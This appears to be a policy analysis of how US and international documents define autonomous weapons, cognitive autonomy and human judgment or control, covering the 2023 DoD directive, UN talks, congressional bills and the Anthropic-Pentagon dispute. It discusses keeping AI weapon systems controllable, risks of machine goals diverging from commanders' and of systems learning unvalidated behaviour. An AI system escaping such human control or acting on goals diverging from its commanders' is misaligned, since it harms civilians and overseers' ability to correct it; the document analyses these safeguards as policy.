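| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Weapons that can need senior review | Autonomous and semi-autonomous | Autonomous, including those that also have a semi-autonomous mode |
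| Exempt defense of crewed platforms | Weapons on board | Weapons on board or linked by a network |
| Unarmed platforms excluded | Unmanned ones | All |
| Waiver | Not for the legal review | No exception for the legal review |

The last change is smaller than it looks because the 2023 directive cites separate department policies as the basis for the legal review, and a waiver of the directive doesn't clearly suspend those policies.

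Michael Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that it did not radically alter the 2012 policy, but considered it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The new definition of a specific target group is an important change for classification. Before 2023, a program could argue that "enemy tanks of this model" was a specific group and that a drone hunting them was semi-autonomous, but the 2023 text rules this out.

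### Design precept 14 and the directive

The 2021 guide's DSP-14 calls for autonomy to select and engage only targets that an authorized human has predefined. The directive allows a weapon to select its own targets after senior review. Whether the two conflict depends on the meaning of "predefined", which the guide's glossary does not define.

| Weapon | DSP-14 if a human must predefine each target or group | DSP-14 if a human may predefine a type of target | 2023 directive |
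|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a tank that an operator marked | Met | Met | Semi-autonomous |
| Searches for radars of types on a human's list | Not met | Met | Autonomous, allowed if senior officials approve |
| Adds new types of target to the list by itself | Not met | Not met | Autonomous, not expressly prohibited |

The looser reading is more natural because the precept covers what the machine may *select*, and there would be little left to select if a human had already chosen each target. The two documents are then compatible, because the precept limits the kinds of target a weapon may attack and the directive determines who must approve a weapon that chooses among them.

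The guide and the directive still differ on weapons that add target types by themselves. The guide advises against this, while the directive leaves the decision to the reviewers, who must check that the targeting logic accounts for risks to non-targets. Since the guide is advisory and does not override the directive, an approved weapon of this kind would need a documented deviation from DSP-14.

A weapon can comply with DSP-14 without being semi-autonomous. For example, a drone that hunts radars from a target list written by a human can satisfy the precept and still need both senior reviews. The contract should replace "predefined" with either "selected by an operator" or "of a type that an authorized human has listed".

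### The United Nations description and the abbreviation LARS

Since agreeing on a mandate in 2013, countries have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The chair's 2025 working text describes a LAWS, roughly, as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify and/or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks.

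The words "identify and/or" make the working text's definition broader than the directive's. A missile that locks on after launch finds and hits its target without further help. The directive treats it as semi-autonomous if an operator selected the target and procedures keep other targets away from the seeker. Under the working text, it could be a lethal autonomous weapon because it identifies and engages the target alone. A government that wanted to exclude the missile could argue that the crew's choice of target was a human intervention in those tasks.

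The directive is broader in another respect, because it also covers non-lethal force. Its glossary has no entry for "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS), although CSIS uses that name for the class the directive defines. A contract that must comply with the directive should use the directive's term, and "LAWS" should be kept for discussions of the UN talks.

In 2015, the Pentagon's gap reviewers listed the older abbreviation LARS among their missing terms. It is probably a variant of "LARs", for lethal autonomous robotics. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used that term in a 2013 report for robotic weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system in almost the same way, so new documents do not need the abbreviation.

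### "Fully autonomous weapons" and the Anthropic dispute

In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had a dispute over issues including the use of Claude in "fully autonomous weapons". Just Security cites the dispute as an example of the directive's categories entering public debate. The 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive's glossary both define "autonomous weapon system", but neither has an entry for "fully autonomous". The 2021 guide defines "fully autonomous", but as an operating mode that can apply to a single function such as navigation.

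A contract that banned the use of a model in "fully autonomous weapons" could therefore mean at least two things. The phrase could cover every autonomous weapon system under the directive, including the ship's gun that shoots down missiles unless an officer stops it, or only weapons that nobody supervises, which would exempt the gun from the ban.

Neither reading would cover software that only suggests targets for a person to decide on. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that models such as Claude and ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets. A supplier that wants to restrict this use, or a military buyer that wants to secure the right to it, would have to name it separately.

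### The 2026 order to update the directive

The White House memorandum NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (June 2026), ordered the update so that the directive would keep pace with AI and so that the AI systems the military adopts would respect the chain of command.

No updated directive was publicly available in early December 2026, three months after the 90-day deadline. The department may have issued one without publishing it. A program that needs a ruling should ask the office of the under secretary for policy whether the 2023 text still applies, since that office receives requests for senior review.

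The memorandum can't replace the missing update, because it doesn't define an autonomous weapon, target selection or human judgment. It does define "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. It also requires national security agencies to adopt only controllable AI, and the updated directive has to be consistent with that policy. This standard could be hard to meet for a drone that uses AI to choose targets after it loses its radio link, since nobody can correct it at that point. The update could solve the problem by requiring supervision, or by accepting limits that people set before launch.

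The 2023 directive does not require a human operator in the loop. It allows weapons that select and engage targets with no further input from an operator, some of them without senior review. Officials have sometimes described it inaccurately. In June 2026 an unnamed Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. Colonel Pelini made much the same mistake in 2021.

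Just Security recommends that the update explain how tightly bounded a specific target group must be and how the directive applies to AI agents that plan and carry out military actions. The first change would help safety engineers more in the short term because it could settle the scattered-formation case.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress may change the rules as well. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, with a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would:

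- write the directive's existing review process into law and specify criteria for testing
- require that operators can supervise a system and intervene or end its operation
- require fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- require records of the data and logic behind target selection
- create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses
- ban the use of autonomy or AI to decide on launching or detonating a nuclear weapon

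The supervision requirement could have the largest effect on classification. Under the directive, only some autonomous weapons are supervised, and supervision helps exempt a few of them from senior review. If the law required supervision for every autonomous weapon, a radar-hunting drone with no link to an operator might be unlawful even if senior officials had approved it. Records of target selection would also help investigators determine whether a person or the machine had chosen a target.

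The House Armed Services Committee's version would instead direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Committee members were concerned about AI that generates target lists or operational plans. Such software can influence who gets attacked even if an operator formally selects each target, so extending the directive would address part of the gap that CSIS describes.

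The full House passed its bill on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) announced that its leaders had released a negotiated text on 8 December 2026. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had each released a version that day. The bill was therefore still not law, and the June provisions could have changed during the negotiations. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) covers standards for networked, autonomous, kinetic defenses against small drones. The directive can exempt such weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them.

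Proposed U.S. bills define autonomous weapons differently. The House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a July draft, reuses the directive's test of whether a weapon can "select and engage" targets alone. S. 4697, a bill before Congress, would instead cover a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention.

Because of the word "or", the second definition, read literally, would include a missile that flies by itself to a tank an operator selected, since the missile engages the target alone. Most guided weapons that the directive classifies as semi-autonomous would be autonomous under that definition. If Congress adopted that wording and the directive did not change, a program would have to record two classes for the same missile and cite the document each class came from.

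## Defining cognitive autonomy

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets, regardless of the kind of reasoning its software uses. "Cognitive autonomy" refers to that reasoning. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide does not define the term, but its table for PSP-5 links it to the risk of a machine's goals diverging from its commanders' goals. The guide also lists a related danger, "perverse instantiation", in which a system causes unintended harm in order to complete its mission. For example, a machine ordered to keep a road clear might push an ambulance off it.

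### What a machine can decide and what it may decide

The Department of Defense comes closest to explaining the term in a chart in Section 3.1 of the 2021 guide. The horizontal axis shows how complex a function's decisions are, and behavior becomes harder to predict toward the right. The vertical axis shows how far people allow the function to act on its decisions, from semi-autonomous at the bottom to fully autonomous at the top. Testing becomes harder toward the right and toward the top.

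The horizontal axis runs from "automatic" through "automated" to "autonomy", which has a behavioral and a cognitive part.

| | Automatic | Automated | Behavioral autonomy | Cognitive autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Verifiable | Formally verifiable | Partially verifiable | TBD |
| Technology | Data processing | Expert system | Artificial intelligence | Apparently also artificial intelligence |
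| Complexity | Simple | Complex | Highly complex | TBD |
| Outputs | Deterministic | Deterministic | Chaotic | TBD |

An automatic function is programmed entirely by people and always gives the same output for the same input. An automated function may reproduce human-level decisions, but it generally repeats steps that people programmed for a specific task. At the autonomous end of the spectrum, machines use AI to learn tasks and then improve with experience. One sentence in the guide describes "autonomous functions" as repeating explicitly programmed actions, but "autonomous" is probably a mistake for "automated", because the sentence appears in the middle of the passage on automated functions.

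The guide never explains how behavioral autonomy differs from cognitive autonomy. The chart is little help, since most entries in its cognitive column are "TBD" (to be determined).

An earlier version of the chart, in slides that Alex presented, has "TBD" in every row of the cognitive column. It also rates behavioral autonomy as "non-verifiable", while the guide rates it "partially verifiable". The rating matters because the guide's table for PSP-9 calls for proper verification and validation of all safety-significant functions in current weapon systems before people are exposed to them. Contractors therefore have a reason to call a function behavioral rather than cognitive, since they can negotiate over "partially verifiable" but there is no agreed method for verifying cognitive functions.

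The two versions also describe the outputs of behavioral autonomy differently, as "probabilistic" in the slides and "chaotic" in the guide. Probabilistic software can respond differently to the same scenario, so testers have to repeat each test. In mathematics, a chaotic system is deterministic, but a tiny change in the input can lead to a very different output, so testers need many slightly different scenarios. Some software needs both kinds of test.

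Alex estimates in a slide deck that testing gets exponentially harder as autonomy increases, because the number of possible states grows so quickly. The slides give no data to support this. For illustration, a function that depends on 10 yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 combinations to test, while one that depends on 30 has more than a billion.

### Definition by understanding

Cognitive autonomy can be defined by what a machine understands. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDP 0-30.2*, a 2017 publication on unmanned aircraft, described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system could choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. An automated system, by contrast, followed predefined rules, so anyone who knew the rules could predict its output. The ministry was defining autonomy in general, but its wording suits the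 narrower term "cognitive autonomy" quite well.

This definition excluded every weapon then in service. The ministry wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were unlikely to exist for many years, "if at all". It classed the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, as automated. According to Watts's 2023 submission to a House of Lords inquiry, *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, the Phalanx can reportedly track six targets at once and, in automatic mode, engage missiles without immediate human supervision.

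In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) argue that such a high threshold let Britain renounce autonomous weapons without limiting the weapons it might build. Watts adds that the definition differed from those of many other states, which made it harder for Britain to lead international talks.

There are arguments for the strict wording. The UK Ministry of Defence warned that manufacturers often call a system autonomous when the British military would call it automated, and a high threshold guards against this. Taddeo and Blanchard accept that defining future systems may help regulators get ahead of the technology. A high threshold is also less of a problem for "cognitive autonomy" than for "autonomous weapon", because a term for a special kind of autonomy can reasonably apply to very few machines.

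Some AI systems may now meet the British definition. In 2022 Taddeo and Blanchard wrote that AI systems lacked the cognitive capabilities it requires and were very unlikely to gain them. Language models can now turn a general instruction into a detailed plan, but people still disagree about whether this is understanding. A reviewer could usefully test a machine by giving it an order, changing the circumstances so that obeying the order literally would defeat its purpose, and observing what the machine does. Since this test measures behavior, the contract might as well define the term by behavior.

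Britain has since withdrawn the publication. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDP 0-01.1* (2023), which sets rules for military terminology, directs writers first to the dictionary, then to NATO's terminology database. The UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, which summarises the Lords committee's findings, recommends that the government adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons. Computer Weekly reported that the government was reluctant to do so.

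### Definition by method

Autonomy can also be defined by how the software reaches its decisions. C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) quotes the Defense Science Board as saying that systems governed by rules that "permit no deviations" are automated, not autonomous. In robotics, "cognitive" often means that a machine learns from experience and reasons about events that nobody planned for.

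This definition is relatively easy to check, because design documents should show whether software learned from data or follows hand-written rules. Taddeo and Blanchard argue that definitions of autonomous weapons should mention the ability to adapt, because this ability separates AI from rule-based automation and makes behavior harder to predict. Of the 12 definitions they compared, only the French and Chinese ones stressed adaptability.

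But definitions based on method become outdated. Expert systems, which apply rules that programmers collect from human specialists, were a leading form of AI in the 1980s. The Pentagon's chart now puts them in the "automated" column, and today's methods may end up there too. A program could reduce this problem by writing a new list of relevant methods into each contract.

A more serious problem is that how a machine was built is a poor guide to what it can do. A neural network that only labels ships in photographs has learned from data, but it makes no plans. A traditional chess program follows hand-written rules and learns nothing, yet it finds sequences of moves that its programmers never considered. A definition based on learning would cover the ship classifier and exclude the chess program. Adding "reasoning" to the definition might cover the chess program too, but reviewers would then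 have to agree on what counts as reasoning.

### Definition by behavior

The third approach defines cognitive autonomy by what the machine does in situations its designers did not list. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes the Defense Science Board's 2016 definition, under which an autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to accomplish goals. Canada's defense department used almost the same wording in 2018. The word "compose" is important because even simple software can select from prepared responses.

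NATO's definitions, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, make a similar distinction. An automated system follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome. An autonomous system decides and acts to accomplish "desired goals, within defined parameters", and its course of action is "optimal but potentially unpredictable". Taddeo and Blanchard object that NATO does not specify whose goals it means or how much situational awareness the machine must have. For safety purposes, "optimal" is also a mistake because it excludes machines that choose bad plans. NATO's later plan for autonomous systems included the goal of a "shared understanding and characterisation" of them, but the public summary contains no definition.

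The main difficulty is deciding which situations count as listed by the designers. Suppose a self-driving truck meets a fallen tree. Its designers planned for obstacles but not for this particular tree. If the tree counts as an unlisted situation, nearly every self-driving vehicle has cognitive autonomy. If "obstacle" covers it, a contractor could list "any battlefield event", and no vehicle would have cognitive autonomy.

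Defenders of this approach can answer that NATO's "defined parameters" already provide a limit. The Defense Science Board's 2016 *Summer Study on Autonomy*, which contains the board's definition, also calls for designs that let people or machines determine whether a deployed system is operating within its "envelope of competence". Both phrases show that a limit is necessary, but each program still has to set its own.

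One possible limit is the machine's confidence in its own predictions. The 2021 guide's table for DSP-13 suggests setting confidence boundaries and returning the decision to a human when a prediction falls outside them. This is a useful safeguard, but it is unreliable as a definition because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction in unfamiliar conditions. The table also warns that models may fail because of unknown shifts in their data.

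The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in Department of Defense (DoD) Systems* (2012) concluded that "levels of autonomy" wrongly imply discrete levels of intelligence and draw attention away from how people and computers work together. It recommended dividing cognitive tasks between the human and the computer, and allowing that division to change during a mission. Its argument is a good reason not to call a whole drone "cognitive", but a weaker objection to classifying one function at a time, as the Pentagon's chart does.

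### Learning after approval

A machine can have cognitive autonomy without learning during operation, but such learning creates a separate safety problem. Under the Department of Defense's 2021 guide, if a machine changes its decision logic after testing, the earlier validation no longer applies to the changed logic.

If a drone's collision-avoidance function passes all 3,000 of a set of independent, representative trials, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials. If the drone later revises that function in flight, the trials tested software that it no longer runs. Some of the evidence may still be useful if engineers can show exactly what changed, but this is difficult with a large neural network. If 20 initially identical drones each learn something different, repeating the original trials for all of them would take 60,000 runs.

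Learning also complicates the legal review of weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard cite concerns from the UN's disarmament research institute and the Red Cross that reviewers can't easily foresee the effects of a weapon that keeps changing as it learns.

The guide's remedy is a "learning mode" that the operator can switch off (OSP-11). With the mode off, the machine uses the decision logic it had at the start of the mission. It may develop new logic and store it for later testing but may not act on it. With the mode on, it can immediately use what it learns. DSP-13 calls for validation before newly learned behavior affects safety functions. The design must isolate the learning function so that switching it off does not interfere with behavior that has already passed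 its tests.

Two inconsistencies need attention in a contract:

- **Unvalidated behavior.** Section 2.2.2 of the guide states that a machine must not be able to use newly learned behavior before validation. It then allows learning mode during a mission if the potential benefit outweighs the risk of using unvalidated logic. A contract can resolve this by following DSP-13 and banning unvalidated changes wherever they could affect a safety-significant function.
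- **Stored data.** The glossary counts changes to the machine's "knowledge base" as learning, but Section 2.2.2 lets the machine update the data that guides its choices while learning mode is off. A drone with fixed decision logic could therefore behave differently after adding a vehicle to its list of threats. Language-model agents raise the same issue, because notes saved from one task can change what an agent does in the next even if the model stays the same.

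A contract could define learning as *any change the system makes to its software or stored data that can alter its later decisions*. It would then need to exempt routine updates to data such as position and fuel level.

A system keeps its cognitive autonomy when its learning is switched off. For example, a drone that learned air combat in simulation may still combine maneuvers in ways nobody anticipated, even if its software never changes again.

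### Planning software that fires nothing

AI agents that help plan military operations show why the chart needs two axes. Just Security describes what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would "plan, test, and execute" multi-step actions, combine incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents fit in the directive's definitions.

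Suppose a commander tells an agent based on a language model to stop an enemy force from crossing a river that night. The agent reads the available reports and proposes three plans, each with a list of targets. An officer chooses a plan and approves each of its targets before other units attack.

The agent belongs at the far right of the chart because it composes plans for situations that its developers could not have listed. It also belongs near the bottom because it can't act on a plan without approval. If the commander later lets it send orders directly to armed drones, it moves straight up the chart, because it has more authority but the same cognitive ability.

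Under the directive, the original arrangement isn't an autonomous weapon system, because a person selects the targets. Under the 2021 guide's table for DSP-14, an algorithm may likewise recommend human targets if an operator makes the final decision. But the agent is autonomous under the Defense Science Board's definition. The board's 2016 report describes autonomy as ranging from expert advisory systems to vehicles, and proposes planning air operations as a research problem in autonomy.

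The agent can also contribute to a mishap without controlling a weapon. If one report describes a building as a command post and a newer one describes it as a shelter, the agent might discard the newer report and list the building as a target. An officer who sees only the finished plan could approve the attack, and the mishap could occur with every weapon working as designed. According to the guide, a machine can influence a safety decision through the information it gives an operator, and MIL-STD-882E has software control categories for software that only informs. A definition of cognitive autonomy should therefore include software that proposes plans as well as software that carries them out.

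### A draft definition

The following wording combines the Defense Science Board's idea of composing a course of action with NATO's requirement for defined parameters. It does not come from any official document. Like the Pentagon's chart, it applies to single functions.

*A software function has cognitive autonomy if, in pursuit of an assigned goal, it can combine actions into a plan that fits none of the plan types in its approved specification. This applies whether or not the function learns, and whether it carries out the plan or only proposes it.*

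*Each plan type shall state the permitted actions, the conditions for using them and the rule for choosing and ordering them, precisely enough for two reviewers to agree on whether a plan fits.*

"Drive to the destination by the fastest mapped road, and stop for obstacles" could be a plan type. "Respond appropriately to enemy action" could not be one, because it contains no rule for choosing a response.

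A reviewer could apply the definition as follows:

1. Ask the contractor for the function's plan types, and reject any that are too vague.
2. Have an independent team write test scenarios that the developers have not seen.
3. Compare the resulting plans with the list. A single workable plan that fits none of the types shows that the function has cognitive autonomy.
4. If no such plan appears, ask the contractor to show from the design that the function cannot produce one. Without that evidence, classify the function as having cognitive autonomy, because a limited number of tests can't rule it out.

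The table compares the draft with the other three definitions. The behavior column assumes no stated limit on the situations covered.

| Function | By understanding | By method | By behavior | Draft definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles according to fixed rules | No | No | No | No |
| Neural network that only labels ships | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hand-written route planner for a truck | No | Doubtful | Arguably yes | No, if its plan types cover every route it can produce |
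| Air-combat software that learned in simulation and no longer changes | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless its design limits it to listed maneuvers |
| Language-model agent that proposes attack plans | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The draft requires precise plan types, which take work to write, and its yes-or-no result does not distinguish a drone that invents a new turn from an agent that plans a whole campaign. A contractor can also avoid the label by adding a separate program that blocks every unlisted plan. This is acceptable if the block works, because the combined function then cannot act on or propose a plan that nobody approved in advance.

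Meeting this definition of cognitive autonomy would not disqualify a function, but the program would have to address the diverging goals described in PSP-5. It would also have to agree with its reviewers on acceptable test evidence, because the guide's entry for verification is still "TBD".

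## Defining human judgment and human control over lethal weapons

The directive's weapon classes don't specify how carefully a person must consider an attack, or whether anyone can stop it once it starts. US policy describes the human role as "judgment", while many governments and campaigners prefer "control". Human judgment is a person's informed decision about the use of force. Human control is a person's power to direct, limit or stop what a weapon does, and either can exist without the other.

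*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) begins with a US Ranger platoon twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Soldiers who aim and fire their own weapons have about as much control over them as anyone can, but they can still shoot the wrong people because exhaustion, darkness or bad information can lead to a bad decision to fire.

In April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica, Serbia, with a guided bomb. NATO had exercised judgment in choosing the bridge, which a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered a legitimate target. But the crew lacked control just before impact. According to General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, the crew member guiding the bomb noticed a passenger train with less than a second left and could no longer divert the bomb. The train's presence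 might have changed the decision to attack, but the crew learned of it too late to act. They then fired a second bomb, which also hit the train. At least ten people died. The committee's members disagreed about whether the second attack was reckless, which is a question of judgment because the crew could have held that bomb back.

Poor human judgment and poor human control need different remedies. Better information, more time and more training improve judgment, while a radio link, an abort function or a limit on where the weapon may fly improves control.

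### The US standard

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary doesn't define the phrase.

The duty concerns the weapon's design, and a separate rule covers the people who authorize, direct or operate it, so a weapon can meet the standard even if a commander later uses it carelessly. The wording covers commanders as well as operators, so the judgment may be a commander's decision to launch, made well before the weapon finds a target.

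The directive gives the phrase some content through more specific requirements:

- Realistic testing must show that the weapon works as anticipated against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must observe the directive's limits on the time and area of an engagement.
- The design must make failures unlikely and limit their consequences.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

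None of these requires a human in the loop. A drone that finds and destroys radars by itself could meet all four if a commander decided where and when to launch it and testing showed that it stayed within those limits.

The United States defended the open wording in a 2016 statement at the UN talks in Geneva. According to Just Security's summary of the statement, the standard is deliberately vague because the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon's operating environment. In a paper for the August 2018 session, the US delegation added that the level can also differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

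The 2018 paper also explained why the United States prefers "judgment" to "control". An operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still approve its suggested strikes by reflex, with little judgment. Automation can help carry out what a person has decided. For example, a crew that fires a homing missile gives up control after launch, but the missile is more likely than an unguided shell to hit the tank they chose.

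### Whether a weapon can fail the US standard

Critics can answer that if nobody has stated which level is appropriate, a program can call any level appropriate. Suppose a contractor argues that a radar-hunting drone needs only a commander's decision at launch, while a reviewer thinks an operator should confirm each radar. Neither can use the phrase itself to prove the other wrong. Just Security notes that the phrase has no formal or agreed definition, and describes the appropriate level as a calculation of risk based on factors that include the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail.

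Defenders can reply that law routinely relies on open standards. Drivers must take reasonable care, and courts find that some have failed to, although no statute lists every careless act. A single fixed level would also work badly. If it required a person to approve every shot, a ship could not defend itself against a salvo of missiles. A level loose enough for the ship would be too loose for a drone in a city.

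This reply is right about fixed levels, but the comparison with courts is weaker. Courts publish their decisions, so drivers and their lawyers can learn what conduct is acceptable, but the Pentagon does not comment on its reviews of particular weapons. The directive's specific requirements help only in part. A weapon can fail them because its display confuses trained operators, but a clear display doesn't prove that the level of judgment was appropriate.

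A program can make the standard possible to fail by stating its own level in advance. The statement should name who decides to use force, what that person must know, how old the information may be, and which changes call for a new decision. For the radar-hunting drone, it might read:

*The commander shall approve each launch on the basis of reconnaissance no more than 30 minutes old, and shall define the search area, its time limit and the types of radar the drone may attack.*

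A senior reviewer could reject this level as too low, and an inspector could later find that a unit had used reconnaissance from the day before.

### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in a paper on British policy that called for such control over individual attacks. The group started from the premise that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, or with an operator who merely presses a button when a computer prompts them. The group chose the word "meaningful" to exclude the second case.

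Later in 2013, Article 36 proposed three elements:

- **Information.** The people who plan and carry out an attack need to know about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
- **Action.** A human operator has to start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the outcome.

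The first element is largely about judgment, although the phrase mentions only control. An operator who can abort an attack but doesn't know why the software chose the target would fail Article 36's test.

The group has kept this position as the diplomatic vocabulary has changed. Article 36's *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supports wording that would treat a weapon as autonomous if it needs only "nominal human input" after activation. It uses "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" as two names for the same requirement. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful human control. Operators would presumably need to know what makes the weapon attack and when it tends to go wrong, but would not need to follow every calculation in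 a neural network.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre offered a version closer to military practice in a 2015 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, and Horowitz later briefed reporters on the 2023 reissue. They proposed three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
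2. Operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful.
3. Designers have designed and tested the weapon, and operators have had the training, to ensure effective control over its use.

The first two components are again about judgment. The third adds control through design, testing and training, and does not require a live link to the weapon. A homing torpedo could satisfy this version if its crew identified the target ship, kept other vessels out of the torpedo's path and knew from tests how the torpedo would behave. The gap between "appropriate judgment" and "meaningful control" is therefore narrower in this version than the phrases suggest.

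### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published a more general theory in 2018. They built on philosophical work about when people are morally responsible for their actions and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

The **tracking** condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a rocket launcher, and an ambulance stops beside it. The commander would regard the ambulance as a reason to wait, so the drone meets the condition in this case if it holds its attack.

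**Tracing** requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what its effects may be. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. If the designers expect the commander to check for civilians, while the commander assumes that the software does so, the drone may fail this condition because nobody fully understands what it can do.

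Neither of the theory's conditions requires someone to steer or watch the weapon, so a drone with no radio link could satisfy both. A drone under constant remote control could still fail to meet them if its operator did not understand how its aiming software worked.

The theory is hard for engineers to apply because no instrument can measure "relevant moral reasons", and people disagree about them. One commander might wait for the ambulance to leave, while another might consider the launcher too dangerous to spare. In 2022, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to make the theory more practical by deriving properties that designers can work toward. One is an explicit description of the situations in which the system may morally operate. Another is that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. A program could turn the first into test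 scenarios, including one with the ambulance, but someone with authority would still have to decide the right response to each.

### Limits on targets, time, place and numbers

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by the Red Cross and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin and colleagues grouped possible measures for human control into limits on the weapon's use, controls on its environment, and interaction between people and the machine. For example, a unit could let a drone attack only armored vehicles, and only for 15 minutes, keep civilians out of the area, and have an operator ready to switch the drone off.

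In 2021 the Red Cross recommended rules based on similar limits. It called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which they are used. It also recommended that people supervise these weapons and be able to step in.

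These limits support both judgment and control. A commander can judge a weapon's likely effects much better if it will search one valley for 15 minutes than a whole province for a day. The limits also restrict what the weapon does after launch, even if nobody can contact it.

A limit on the number of attacks can prevent harm that limits on time and area would allow. If a swarm of 20 drones enters a 10 km² area for ten minutes and each drone can attack once, the swarm could carry out 20 attacks without exceeding either limit. If the drones' software misclassifies tractors as tanks, all 20 attacks could hit tractors. A limit of three attacks would force a pause in which a person could check the results. However, the drones would need a reliable way to share the count, because otherwise each one might attack after the limit had been reached.

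### Objections to meaningful human control

Without further definition, "meaningful" is no clearer than "appropriate", and Just Security calls the two equally ambiguous. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 that the phrase "meaningful human control" attracted wide support partly because it was imprecise, and proposed existing humanitarian law as the minimum for interpreting it. Humanitarian law, also called the law of war, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions.

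Campaigners reply that the content of a standard and the consequence of failing it are what matter. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls for the UN text to include an express ban on any weapon whose nature rules out meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch would also accept the UN draft's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", because it considers the choice of term less important. A ban would give the phrase a consequence that the US standard lacks, but it would also make a precise definition more urgent, because governments would need to know which weapons to give up.

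Another objection is that control is impossible at the speed of some attacks. At the UN talks in 2026, Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defense, where threats can arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully during the operation. This is a strong argument against requiring continuous control of every weapon. It is weaker against the limits proposed by the Red Cross and SIPRI, since an officer can decide in advance which kinds of incoming object the system may attack, in which part of the sky and for how long.

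The US delegation's point that automation can carry out human decisions more accurately raises a further problem. A rule that measured control by the number of actions left to people could favor a hand-aimed gun over a guided missile that kills fewer bystanders. The Red Cross avoids this by focusing on control over a weapon's *effects*, an approach under which the missile may be better controlled than the gun.

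With these replies, human control no longer means constant control, and people can exercise much of it before launch. Critics could fairly ask how it then differs from judgment. The difference is that a decision made before launch limits the weapon only if something enforces it. A commander may decide that a drone should attack only inside one valley, but controls where it attacks only if the drone reliably stops at the edge.

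### How the terms merged in the safety briefings

The safety specialists who reviewed the 2007 guide mixed the two vocabularies. In 2015 Demmick asked for "appropriate and meaningful" human judgment, and Alex later asked for "appropriate and meaningful" human control. Both phrases combine the directive's word "appropriate" with the campaigners' word "meaningful". Both briefings cite the directive and the UN discussions as grounds, but the directive's standard is human judgment, so it doesn't support Alex's request for human control.

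Both briefings also criticize the guide for not ensuring a human in the loop. This is distinct from human judgment and human control, and it guarantees neither, since a person in the loop may approve targets by reflex and then have no way to call off the attack.

The change of noun could affect whether a real design passes. Suppose a commander studies good reconnaissance and then launches a radar-hunting drone that has no radio link. The drone could satisfy the 2015 wording because the commander made an informed decision, but it would probably fail the later wording if "control" includes the power to stop an attack.

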